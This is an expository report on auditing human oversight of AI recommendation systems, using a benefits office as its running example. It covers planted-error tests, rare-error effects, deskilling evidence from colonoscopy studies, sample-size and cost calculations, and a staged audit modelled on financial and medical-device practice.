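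This matters to an auditor who wants to save time by making half of the test recommendations wrong. Suppose the caseworkers catch 78% of the errors in the test and reject 22% of the correct recommendations. Their d' is then about 1.54 and their criterion is zero. In live use, where only 5% of recommendations are wrong, they will probably be more reluctant to override, and the auditor can use the office's log to estimate by how much. If they override 12.5% of all live recommendations, the only criterion that fits with a d' of 1.54 is about 0.51. At that criterion they catch 60% of errors, which is 18 percentage points lower than in the test.

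The correction works only if caseworkers can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones as well in live use as in the test. Caruso and colleagues' average supports this assumption, but results varied between studies. A test with the real error rate does not depend on it, though the auditor then needs 200 files to include ten errors.

Most of this research involves searching pictures for things like letters, weapons or tumours, which is a different task from reading a benefits file. The shift was larger when researchers told people after every trial whether they had been right. Caseworkers rarely find out, so they may shift less. In some classification experiments without feedback, people shifted the opposite way and began to see the rare category too often.

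These findings complicate the case for giving caseworkers feedback. If the office tells them after each file whether the recommendation was right, they will hear "right" 19 times out of 20 and may stop expecting errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested a way to avoid this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images, and the researchers set the share at either 20% or 50% in the images that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when that share was 50%, and also when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no.

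*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. The office could similarly give feedback on a selection of old files in which half of the recommendations were wrong, but it would have to watch the false override rate.

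### Awareness of the test

Caseworkers who know that someone is scoring them may read more carefully than usual, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. There is little evidence on how large this effect is. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce their tendency to miss targets more often when they were rare. Using a realistic error rate in the test therefore wouldn't correct a result that observation had inflated.

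Spreading planted errors over several months helps keep caseworkers working as they normally do during a test, and the office can check its log to see whether this has worked well enough. If caseworkers usually spend six minutes on a file but spend nine once the test begins, the test is measuring unusually careful work.

The auditor can also have a second reviewer examine decisions made before anyone knew about the audit, since that knowledge can't have affected them. Suppose this review finds that caseworkers caught 45% of real errors, while the test finds that they caught 60% of planted ones. Part of the gap may exist because caseworkers tried harder when they knew about the audit, and part may exist because the planted errors were easier to catch. Comparing how well caseworkers did at the start and end of the test period can help to separate the two explanations, since extra effort usually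 fades.

### Attention over a long shift

Overseers often have to watch for long periods while little happens, and Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

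That explanation partly conflicts with a shift in the response criterion, but the two can produce similar audit figures. A caseworker who isn't paying attention accepts wrong and correct recommendations alike, so her detection and false override rates both fall, as they would if she had become more reluctant to override. To tell them apart, the auditor can include a few errors that nobody who opened the file could miss, such as a recommendation based on another applicant's documents. If caseworkers accept one in ten of these, they aren't reading every file, and telling them to be more suspicious won't help much.

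How quickly attention fades depends on the work. At busy times, airport screeners began to miss more fictional threats after ten minutes, while the coding testers in Anthropic's experiment did worst after 50 or more requests.

An auditor should spread planted errors over the whole shift and report results according to how long caseworkers have worked since their last break. Suppose caseworkers catch 70% of errors in the first two hours, 60% in the middle of the day and 50% in the last two hours. A test run only from nine to ten in the morning would have given a catch rate of 70%. The office can also use the pattern to decide what to try, such as adding a break before the last two hours or moving the riskiest refusals to the morning.

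### Planted errors that are too easy

Planted errors tend to be cleaner than real ones. In the Auckland programming course, students fixed planted bugs far more often than natural ones, although how the researchers chose where to plant bugs may explain part of the gap.

Planted errors can also change the performance an auditor is trying to measure. Becker and colleagues had people search for two rare targets, the letters T and O, among similar shapes. In some blocks they added 50 extra trials that always contained a target and ended with feedback. When all the extra targets were Ts, for example, people found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os. In a version with eye tracking, where 80% of the extra targets were one letter, overall detection rose from 68% to 76%. People looked first at shapes that resembled the more common extra target.

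This could happen at the benefits office too. If most planted errors contradict a payslip, caseworkers will learn to check payslips. They will catch more real errors of that kind for as long as the test runs, but no more of those caused by an overlooked dismissal letter. (An office might want this effect and keep planting errors permanently. It would then need to plant every kind of error it cares about.)

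One remedy is to weight the detection rate for each type of error by that type's share of real errors. Suppose half of the planted errors contradict a payslip, and caseworkers catch 80% of them. The other half involve an overlooked document, and caseworkers catch 40% of those, so the overall detection rate is 60%. If a second review of live decisions shows that only one in five real errors contradicts a payslip and the rest involve an overlooked document, a better estimate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%. At that rate, caseworkers would catch 24 of the month's 50 errors instead of 30.

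Weighting can't correct for kinds of error that nobody has thought to plant. It also works only if a planted payslip error is as hard to spot as a real one, which is more likely if the auditor bases it on a real mistake.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this presupposes a correct answer for every file. Questions of fairness often have none, because, as Langer and colleagues point out, no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a less accurate benefits system handles 100 employees, of whom 80 are entitled to support, and 100 self-employed people, of whom 50 are:

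| | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled and granted | 72 | 45 |
| Entitled but refused | 8 | 5 |
| Not entitled but granted | 4 | 10 |
| Not entitled and refused | 16 | 40 |

The system is fair by one definition, because it refuses 10% of entitled people and grants support to 20% of those who aren't entitled, among both employees and the self-employed. By another definition it favours employees, since it grants 76% of their applications and only 55% of those from the self-employed. By a third it treats employees worse, because 33% of the refusals they receive are wrong, compared with 11% for the self-employed. As long as the groups differ in how many people are entitled, no system can make the error rates, the grant rates and the reliability of its decisions all equal.

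A caseworker who overrides refusals to bring the two grant rates closer together corrects unfairness by the second definition and may create it by the first. The auditor can't settle which definition is right, but she can ask the office to choose one in writing before the test. She can then score the caseworkers against that definition and publish the figures for the other definitions too.

In other cases, a correct answer exists, but people learn it only if they decide a certain way. Suppose a bank's loan officers review an AI system's recommendations and lend to 600 of 1,000 applicants, 30 of whom fail to repay. Nobody learns whether the other 400 would have repaid. If the officers become stricter and refuse 100 of the 600, defaults might drop from 30 to 15. That means 85 of the 100 newly refused applicants would have repaid, but the bank sees only that its default rate fell from 5% to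 3%, which looks like better oversight.

Random assignment can show the difference between two arrangements, as in the Wisconsin court trial. The bank could estimate how many of its refusals are wrong by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. That costs money, and a loan can harm someone who cannot repay it. The benefits office can check its refusals more easily, because entitlement depends on facts that already exist. An investigator can contact a random sample of refused applicants and check whether they were entitled.

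Even when no correct answer is known, an auditor can test whether overseers treat like cases alike. She writes pairs of fictional files that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the applicant's name, and attaches the same recommendation to both. A different caseworker judges each version, so that nobody notices the pairing. She also includes pairs of identical files to measure how often two caseworkers disagree anyway.

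Suppose caseworkers reach different decisions on the two applications in 12 of 100 identical pairs, and in 14 of 100 pairs in which one applicant has a foreign-sounding name. The totals are nearly the same, but if the applicant with the foreign-sounding name does worse in 12 of the 14, chance is an unlikely explanation. If both applicants were equally likely to do worse, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The test measures only consistency, so a caseworker who refuses everyone would pass it.

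When a case requires judgment, such as whether someone has looked hard enough for a job, the auditor can use an expert panel's decisions in place of a correct answer. Each member should decide alone, without seeing the AI's recommendation. The auditor then scores caseworkers on the files where nearly all panel members agree, and reports the disputed files separately.

Panel members may all miss the same errors, however. Epping and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells that appeared in 10% of images. Individuals missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven people appeared to miss even more. When each person is more likely to be wrong than right, majority voting makes mistakes more likely. If three experts each have a 40% chance of spotting a subtle error, and they judge independently, the majority will spot it only 35% of the time. It may help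 to give the panel a set of files in which errors are common, and to ask each member how confident she is.

### Why results expire

Even a sound result describes only the version of the system, the caseworkers and the mix of applications that were tested. If six of the twelve caseworkers catch 70% of errors and the other six catch 50%, the office's detection rate is 60%. If the better six leave and their replacements catch 40%, the rate falls to 45%, even with the same software and rules.

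Applications change too. After a factory closes, for example, the office may receive hundreds of files with redundancy payments, a kind of case that neither the system's developers nor the auditor had in mind. Gaube and colleagues also warn of model drift, where a system's performance gets worse over time.

Even an update that improves the system can lower the detection rate. If the share of wrong recommendations drops from 5% to 1%, the remaining errors may be subtler and caseworkers have less reason to expect them, so they might catch 40% of errors instead of 60%. Applicants would still be better off, since six errors a month would get through instead of 20, but the old detection rate would no longer apply. The auditor should record the software version, the staff and the mix of cases with every result, so that a later reader can see what has changed.

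### Whether overseers lose skill

Overseers may also get worse at the job because the system does so much of it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the AI was introduced.

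Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

The main objection is that something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas with or without AI. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors hurried. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also saw the largest drops,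 which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the numbers but dispute that they show harm. They suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

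Later studies are more reassuring. An editorial from October 2025, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, discusses work by Okumura and colleagues on more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. They found no decline in doctors' performance in procedures without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered only one centre, its authors included developers of the AI system, and three years of ordinary learning could hide some loss of skill.

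Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but adjusting for differences between the doctors removed nearly all of that rise. Neither change was statistically significant.

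The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors once they no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so a temporary effect could explain both findings. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, and its uncertainty range for experienced doctors includes a drop from 28% to about 23%. Skill loss is a plausible risk, but these studies don't establish that it happens or how fast.

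They also measure how well doctors work without AI, which is only part of what an overseer needs. Caseworkers at the benefits office need to be able to decide cases on their own when the system breaks down, and probably also to judge whether a recommendation is wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the system off. The office could have caseworkers decide a few closed files each month without seeing a recommendation, and track how often they are right.

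Auditors should start measuring people's unaided work before the system goes live. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced. Afterward, during the same months, they found them in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later rates makes the AI seem helpful, but even the rate with AI was lower than the original rate. An office that first measures its caseworkers' unaided work two years after buying a system may be using a baseline that the system has already lowered.

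### What carries over to another workplace

A second benefits office with the same software may want to use the first office's results instead of running its own test. It can have more confidence in the direction of an effect than in its size. Caruso and colleagues estimate that a new study of rare targets would most likely find a shift towards reluctance of between 0.1 and 3.5 standard deviations. The second office can therefore expect rare errors to make its caseworkers more reluctant to override the software. Experience may not protect them, since professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The size of the effect also varied widely among the Polish centres, even though they all used the same AI system. Their drops in adenoma detection ranged from less than one percentage point to 12.

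Test results from a different kind of work are even less useful, because overseers may need different skills. Langer and colleagues say, for example, that people who oversee hiring or credit scoring may need training in moral reasoning.

Test failures often carry over to live use more reliably than successes. If the first office's caseworkers missed every error from the outdated address register because nothing in the file revealed it, caseworkers with the same files and screen will miss those errors too. The 60% detection rate is less likely to carry over, because the second office may allow half as much time per file or receive twice as many applications from self-employed people.

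The second office can also reuse the planted errors, the matched pairs and the panel's answers if the same entitlement rules apply and its caseworkers haven't heard about the files. It can then run a short test to see whether its own detection rate is close to 60%.

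## What tests cost and how large they must be

How many planted errors an auditor needs depends on what she wants to claim. Suppose the benefits office wants to show that its caseworkers catch more than 90% of wrong recommendations. If their true detection rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching 29 errors out of 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So if they do catch all 29, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%. (With 28 errors the chance would be 5.2%, which is just too high.)

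This test is short, but even a very good office would usually fail it. Caseworkers who catch 95% of errors would catch all 29 only 23% of the time. If the auditor allows one miss, she needs 46 errors in the test, and the same caseworkers would still pass only 32% of the time.

An office whose caseworkers catch around 60% needs an estimate of the rate more than a pass mark. The usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

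where p is the expected detection rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence. For a rate near 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.24/0.01 = 92.2, so the auditor needs 93 errors. A margin of five points takes four times as many, 369.

Comparing two arrangements requires an even larger test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught, the auditor needs about 350 errors in each arm. *Confirmation bias* reports an experiment in which people each researched the answers to 48 questions, some of them with a list of guidelines. It gives 106 as the number of participants needed for a 90% chance of detecting four more correct answers per person. At about 20 minutes per question, that comes to nearly 1,700 hours of research.

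### Why one person's answers count for less

These formulas assume that the results are independent, meaning that knowing one error was caught doesn't help predict whether the next will be. That isn't true when the same caseworker reviews both, because a careful caseworker tends to catch many errors and a hurried one tends to miss many. The tenth answer from the same person therefore adds less information than the first answer from somebody new.

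Statisticians describe this with the correlation, ρ, between two answers from the same person. If the average detection rate is 60%, a correlation of 0.1 means that caseworkers' individual rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so most caseworkers would catch between 45% and 75% of errors.

The correlation doesn't matter if the auditor's claim covers only the twelve caseworkers who work there now. She has tested all of them, so 96 errors, or eight each, are enough. But if the office wants to claim that people it hires next year will do about as well under the same arrangement, the twelve are a sample of possible caseworkers, and they may be unusually good. The auditor then has to multiply the number of errors by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each person reviews and ρ is the correlation. With 30 errors each and a correlation of 0.1,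 the design effect is 3.9, so 360 errors give about as much information as 92 independent ones.

| Correlation | Errors for each of twelve caseworkers | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 96 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 144 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 360 |
| 0.2 | No number is enough | – |

The last row reflects a limit: twelve people can never provide more information than 12/ρ independent errors would, however long the test goes on. At a correlation of 0.2, that limit is only 60. Testing more people is far more efficient than lengthening the test. At a correlation of 0.1, 24 caseworkers would need only six errors each, or 144 in total. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) similarly recommends more raters per item in studies where people rate the output of language software. It found that a common design, with three raters and 100 items, was usually too small to detect anything but a large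 difference.

The 0.1 is an assumption. A pilot can give a rough idea of the real figure, and an auditor who has none should report how the margin changes under several values. The claim about future staff also assumes that the office will keep hiring similar people. (With only twelve people, a careful statistician would replace the 1.96 with 2.20, which widens the margin from 10 points to about 11.)

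### Hours of caseworkers' time

Caseworkers also have to review correct recommendations, which takes most of the time. If 5% of the test files contain an error, a test with 360 errors needs 7,200 files. At five minutes a file, that is 600 hours, or 50 for each caseworker. If 25% contain an error, the test needs 1,440 files and takes 120 hours, or ten for each caseworker.

| Whom the claim covers | Errors | Time if 5% of files are wrong | Time if 25% are wrong |
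|---|---|---|---|
| The twelve current caseworkers | 96 | 160 hours | 32 hours |
| Future caseworkers as well | 360 | 600 hours | 120 hours |

These figures leave out briefings and breaks, and assume the test takes place outside normal work. The cheaper test is also less like live use, because people tend to override more readily when errors are common.

An office whose software can reliably stop planted decisions could instead mix 30 wrong and 30 correct recommendations for fictional applicants into each month's real files. After a year, caseworkers would have reviewed 360 planted errors. This would add only 60 hours of work, since they would have reviewed the real files anyway, and would raise the share of wrong recommendations only from 5% to about 7.5%. The drawback is that the provider may update the system or caseworkers may leave before the year is over.

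### Building the cases and paying the specialist

Someone also has to write the errors and establish the correct answer for every file. The office can save money by giving all twelve caseworkers the same 30 errors, but then the result depends heavily on whether those 30 happen to be hard. If two caseworkers' answers to the same error also have a correlation of 0.1, the margin grows from 10 points to 11.3. With four sets of 30 errors, and three caseworkers reviewing each set, the margin is 10.2 points, which seems a fair compromise.

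Langer and colleagues give no prices for the specialists these tests require. Here is a rough budget for the test in which 25% of files are wrong, using four sets of files. Office staff cost €40 an hour and the outside specialist €300. The times are guesses.

| Work | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 120 wrong recommendations | One hour each | 120 | €4,800 |
| Adapting 360 closed files with correct ones | Ten minutes each | 60 | €2,400 |
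| Checking all 480 answers | Two people, five minutes each | 80 | €3,200 |
| Caseworkers' reviews | 1,440 at five minutes each | 120 | €4,800 |
| Design and analysis by a specialist | €300 an hour | 60 | €18,000 |
| Total | | 440 | €33,200 |

The caseworkers' time, which managers may worry about most, is about a seventh of the total cost. If 5% of files are wrong, the test would cost about €78,000 under the same assumptions, partly because somebody has to prepare and check 2,400 files instead of 480.

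A repeat should cost less, about €16,000 if half the files can be reused and the specialist needs only 20 hours. Repeating the full test after every software update would still be expensive, so an office might run it once and then use a smaller test with a few dozen errors after each update. The smaller test can detect a collapse in the detection rate but not a drop of five points.

Experiments with members of the public look much cheaper. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) calculated that it needed 230 people to compare four conditions. It recruited 324, of whom 90 failed attention checks, and paid each £3.80 for an expected half hour. That is about £1,230 before small bonuses and any platform fees, but the evidence is about people recruited online rather than the overseers being audited. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), an open-source framework for such studies, includes a script that estimates the number of participants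 and the cost from earlier responses. An auditor could make the same estimates from a pilot at the office.

### What the published figures cover

Published estimates of compliance costs are easy to mistake for the price of an audit. The smallest, £111 per organisation, comes from the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. It covers the time one manager would spend reading the regulator's new guidance once, at 75 words a minute. The ICO calls the figure a conservative lower bound and lists fairness testing and record keeping among the ongoing compliance costs, without estimating them.

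In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated for the European Commission that human oversight would cost €7,764 a year for each AI system. Of this, €6,400 pays for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for software, and €864 for 27 hours of administration, including eight hours for staff training. The estimate doesn't include testing whether the overseers catch errors. It also doesn't cover twelve people reading files, so it fits a system that someone glances at occasionally better than it fits the benefits office.

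The same study has better benchmarks for a document review. Renda and colleagues estimate that a notified body's review of one product's documentation costs €3,000 to €7,500, and that a yearly outside audit of a provider's quality management system costs up to about €9,000. At the €300 an hour they use for external auditors, three eight-hour days at the benefits office would cost €7,200. By these figures, the planted error test costs between four and eleven times as much as a document review. This comparison is rough because the published prices concern providers and are from 2021, and the test budget is invented.

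Renda and colleagues also assumed €10,000 for testing a product. Experts at their workshop didn't endorse this figure and suggested the cost might be higher, because there were no common procedures for testing AI systems. That probably applies even more to testing overseers, where each auditor currently has to invent the method.

Standards could bring costs down. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus, estimates that compliance and verification would cost 34% more without harmonised standards. The figure comes from a survey of what companies expect, not from measured costs, and 40% of respondents gave no estimate. The document appears to count them as expecting no increase, and leaving them out would raise the figure to about 57%. It also estimates that a provider's documentation and information duties cost about €8,000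 per high-risk system, so a provider may already spend as much on describing its system as a deployer would on a checklist audit.

### Who should pay

Small organisations can fairly complain that testing burdens them more, because the number of errors a test needs depends on the precision of the claim and hardly on the size of the office. A town with two caseworkers needs the same 93 errors to estimate their current detection rate to within 10 points, which means 47 for each caseworker instead of the eight at the benefits office. If the town paid €33,200 for a test, its cost per application would be six times that of the benefits office. The test could also never reveal much about future staff, because it covers only two people. At a correlation of 0.1, their results are equivalent to at most 20 independent errors, which leaves a margin of about 21 points.

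Tests also take staff time away from applicants' files. The 380 hours the benefits office's own staff would spend on the test are enough to review more than 4,500 files.

KI Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme KIBV Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a statement by a German AI industry association, says the Act has burdened start-ups and small firms disproportionately. One member company complains of spending "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" without making its product any better. But the association speaks mainly for developers, whose costs are a poor guide to those of an office that buys a finished system. The widely quoted figure of €400,000 for a small business also reflects providers' costs. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, explains that the sum covers a new quality management system (€193,000 to €330,000)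 and a year's maintenance (€71,400). Only providers need such a system, and only those without one would pay the full amount.

The ICO points out that when automated decisions go wrong, individuals often suffer the delay, stress and unfair outcomes, and the organisation doesn't. It doesn't estimate the total harm. It also notes that people dealing with a public body often can't go elsewhere, so a benefits office won't lose customers over poor oversight. A wrongful refusal saves the office money unless the applicant appeals.

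Suppose that the benefits office's errors are all wrongful refusals, and that each one its caseworkers miss does €500 worth of harm to a family. At a detection rate of 60%, they miss 20 a month, which adds up to €120,000 of harm a year. A €33,200 test would be worth its cost if it led to changes that prevented 67 of these refusals, which would mean raising the detection rate from 60% to a little over 71% for one year. This calculation leaves out the cost of the changes themselves. The office's accounts would include the cost of the test but not the harm prevented.

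So an estimate that counts only what organisations spend will make testing look like poor value. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) similarly criticises the Commission's estimates of the savings from its amendments as one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh those savings. The harm to applicants is a good reason to run tests, but it doesn't follow that a town with two caseworkers should pay for them alone.

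Testing AI agents may cost too much even for larger organisations. Mitchell and colleagues argue that most deployers can't afford to test an agent's many-step behaviour thoroughly, and that people therefore have to supervise it while it runs. That makes it more important to know whether those people notice mistakes. An organisation that tests neither the agent nor its supervisors doesn't know what errors the agent makes or whether anyone would catch them.

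### Sharing a test

Offices could share most of the costs of a test. If ten small towns use the same system under the same entitlement rules, one specialist can design the test and one set of files can serve them all. Pooling the results also means each caseworker can review fewer files for the same precision. With twenty caseworkers and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same caseworker, eight wrong files each are enough for a margin of error of 10 percentage points. If 25% of the files are wrong, each caseworker reviews 32 files, which takes under three hours.

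The result is an average across the ten towns, though. Each town's two caseworkers see only 16 errors between them, so a town's own rate has a margin of error of at least 24 points, and one overworked office can go unnoticed if the other nine do well. A town that caught only two of its 16 errors would still stand out. Towns also differ in workload and management as well as in staff, so ten may be too few to represent the rest of the country.

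An association of towns or a national benefits agency could share or subsidise the cost of testing oversight. Participants at the workshop held by Renda and colleagues discussed similar ideas for providers. They suggested platforms through which small companies could share the cost of quality management systems, and some mentioned Singapore's practice of subsidising tests for small firms.

The provider could also run the test. It knows the system's failures best and can spread the cost over every customer, so it makes sense for the provider to pay for the files and the test software. But it has a commercial interest in a good result and could choose errors that are easy to catch.

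A sensible split would have the provider pay for building the cases and an independent body select the errors, keep them secret and replace them often. Each office would supply its own caseworkers, working under their normal conditions. Offices could pay in proportion to the number of applications they handle, so a town with 166 a month would pay about a sixth of what the benefits office does.

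## How to combine checklists and tests in one audit

A planted-error test costs several times as much as a document review, so an auditor needs rules for when to run the test. Financial auditors and medical device makers already have such rules. Both check a safeguard on paper before they test whether people can make it work.

### How financial auditors test a control

A control is a step that a company adds to its work to catch mistakes or fraud, such as having a manager approve every large invoice. The PCAOB is the board that regulates auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its standard *AS 2201* has auditors test both the design and the operation of a control.

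To test the design, the auditor works out whether the control would prevent or detect serious errors if people with the right authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. She interviews staff, watches them work and reads documents, often while following a single transaction from start to finish. To test the operation, she checks whether staff carry out the control as designed and have the authority and competence it needs. The standard ranks her evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people (which is never enough on its own), watching them, reading records, and carrying out the control again herself.

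A checklist audit at the benefits office mostly tests how the control is designed. A blind second review of caseworkers' decisions comes closest to repeating the control.

Some of the standard's other rules suit AI oversight too. An auditor who finds no mistakes in the accounts can't infer that a control works, just as the office can't infer from a year without successful appeals that its caseworkers catch errors. Riskier controls require more evidence. Concluding that a control fails generally takes less evidence than concluding that it works, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort.

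GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, gives a table of sample sizes in its *Financial Audit Manual*. An auditor who draws 45 items and finds no deviation, meaning no case where staff skipped the control, can be 90% confident that they skip it at most 5% of the time. She can draw the same conclusion from one deviation in 78 items or two in 105. She has to define a deviation before she starts. An item with a missing document counts as a deviation if she can't check it another way. If she finds too many deviations, she can't just draw more items and use the same table for the larger sample.

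These samples suit steps that leave a trace in a log. For example, an auditor could draw 45 files and see whether the caseworker opened the payslips each time. But the samples don't suit the judgement the caseworker then makes. In GAO's example, a deviation is an invoice that no authorised person has approved and initialled, but a manager can initial an invoice without reading it. If an auditor applied the 45-item rule to planted errors, an office whose caseworkers catch 95% of them would fail about nine times in ten.

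### How device makers test users

A nurse who misreads an infusion pump can seriously harm a patient, so manufacturers have to show that people can use their devices safely. The international standard IEC 62366-1, in the edition from IEC (2020), sets out a process for this. In simplified form, the manufacturer:

1. describes who will use the device, for what and where;
2. identifies the mistakes users could make and the harm these could cause;
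3. selects the dangerous situations that the final test must include;
4. designs the device and evaluates early versions;
5. tests the finished device.

Medical Device HQ's *The usability engineering process and key terms* explains that the dangers a manufacturer documents determine what it evaluates at the end. An auditor of AI oversight can link her checklist to her tests in the same way, by turning the failures she finds with the checklist into planted errors.

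The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) is more specific about the final test. Participants should represent the real users and perform every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm, using the final design under realistic conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users and rarely accepts the manufacturer's own employees. Participants should get the same training as real users, then have a break before the test, because people forget what they learn.

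(These details date from the 2016 version. According to Research Collective, a consultancy, the revision of August 2026 left the central framework intact, and Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) agrees that expectations for the final test haven't fundamentally changed.)

The figure of 15 participants comes from an experiment in which samples of that size found at least 90% of the known problems in a piece of software. It is meant for finding problems rather than estimating how often they occur, and FDA sets no minimum success rate. Instead, the manufacturer has to find the cause of every dangerous mistake. In one hypothetical example, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no mistake mention the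 same problem. The manufacturer changes the screen and tests again, and nobody repeats the mistake.

If participants make dangerous mistakes and the manufacturer proposes more training, it has to provide data showing that the training would reduce the risk enough. Auditors of AI oversight should adopt this rule, because a training course is often the easiest thing for an office to offer after a bad result.

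The sample size is less useful here because the benefits office can test all twelve of its caseworkers, while a device maker can't test all its customers. The auditor needs a detection rate as well as a list of problems, since caseworkers may struggle with the same screen whether they miss one error in ten or nine in ten.

### A staged audit

The audit below builds on Langer and colleagues' proposal to add a test where a checklist result is unclear, and on the practices of financial auditors and device makers. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

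| Stage | When to start | Evidence | Pass rule | If the office fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Before the system goes live, or after an important change | Documents, the screen, interviews | The office meets every essential item | It fixes the missing items before anyone runs a test |
| Records | After a passed checklist and about three months of live use | Logs and a blind second review of overrides and approvals | Caseworkers open the evidence, and their detection rate isn't clearly below the minimum | It finds and repairs the cause, then the auditor examines new records |
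| Planted errors | After a pass on both checklist and records | Detection and false override rates, by type of error | Both rates meet limits set in advance | It redesigns the oversight, narrows the system's use or withdraws it |
| Experiment | When at least two arrangements look workable and the choice matters | Results under each arrangement, with random assignment | One arrangement clearly does less harm | It keeps the simpler arrangement |

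A checklist item is essential if caseworkers couldn't catch and correct errors without it. Access to the applicant's documents is essential, but a signature on the training policy isn't. The auditor should mark the essential items before her visit.

An office that hasn't launched its system yet should run the planted error test before launch and review the records afterwards, so that applicants aren't the test subjects for three months.

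An office that fails the planted error test shouldn't get another attempt until it has changed something. If an office with poor oversight has a 10% chance of passing by luck each time, it has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts without changing anything.

### What each stage adds

In this invented example, oversight works in 1,000 offices and doesn't work in another 1,000. Where it works, 95% of offices pass the checklist and 90% pass the planted-error test. Where it doesn't, 70% still pass the checklist but only 10% pass the test.

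| | Oversight works | Oversight doesn't work | Share where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offices | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Fail the checklist | 50 | 300 | 14% |
| Pass the checklist | 950 | 700 | 58% |
| Pass the checklist, fail the test | 95 | 630 | 13% |
| Pass both | 855 | 70 | 92% |

If an auditor starts out 50% confident that the oversight works, a passed checklist raises that confidence only to 58%, while a failed one lowers it to 14%. After a passed checklist, passing the planted error test raises confidence from 58% to 92%.

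Checking records gives stronger evidence than a checklist but weaker evidence than a test. If 90% of offices with working oversight pass the records stage and 60% of offices without it do, a pass raises confidence that an office's oversight works from 58% to 67%. Passing the planted error test then raises it to 95%.

These results depend on how common working oversight is among the offices audited. If oversight works in only one office in five, an office that passes both the checklist and the planted error test has a 75% chance of having working oversight.

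They also assume that the results are independent within each group. This means that among offices where oversight doesn't work, those that pass the checklist are no more likely than the rest to pass the test, and the same holds where it does work. This assumption could easily be false, since a manager who tidies up the paperwork before an audit may also coach the caseworkers. But even if every office that passes the test by luck had also passed the checklist, confidence would still be just under 90%. The accuracy of the 10% figure matters more. If coaching let 30% of the offices with poor oversight pass the test, confidence after both passes would be only 80%.

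At the prices estimated earlier, a document review costs about €7,200 and a planted error test €33,200. Since 17.5% of offices fail the checklist and don't need the test, the checklist saves an average of about €5,800 per office on tests, which is less than it costs. It is still worthwhile because failed items show the office what to repair, and the visit supplies the list of errors to plant.

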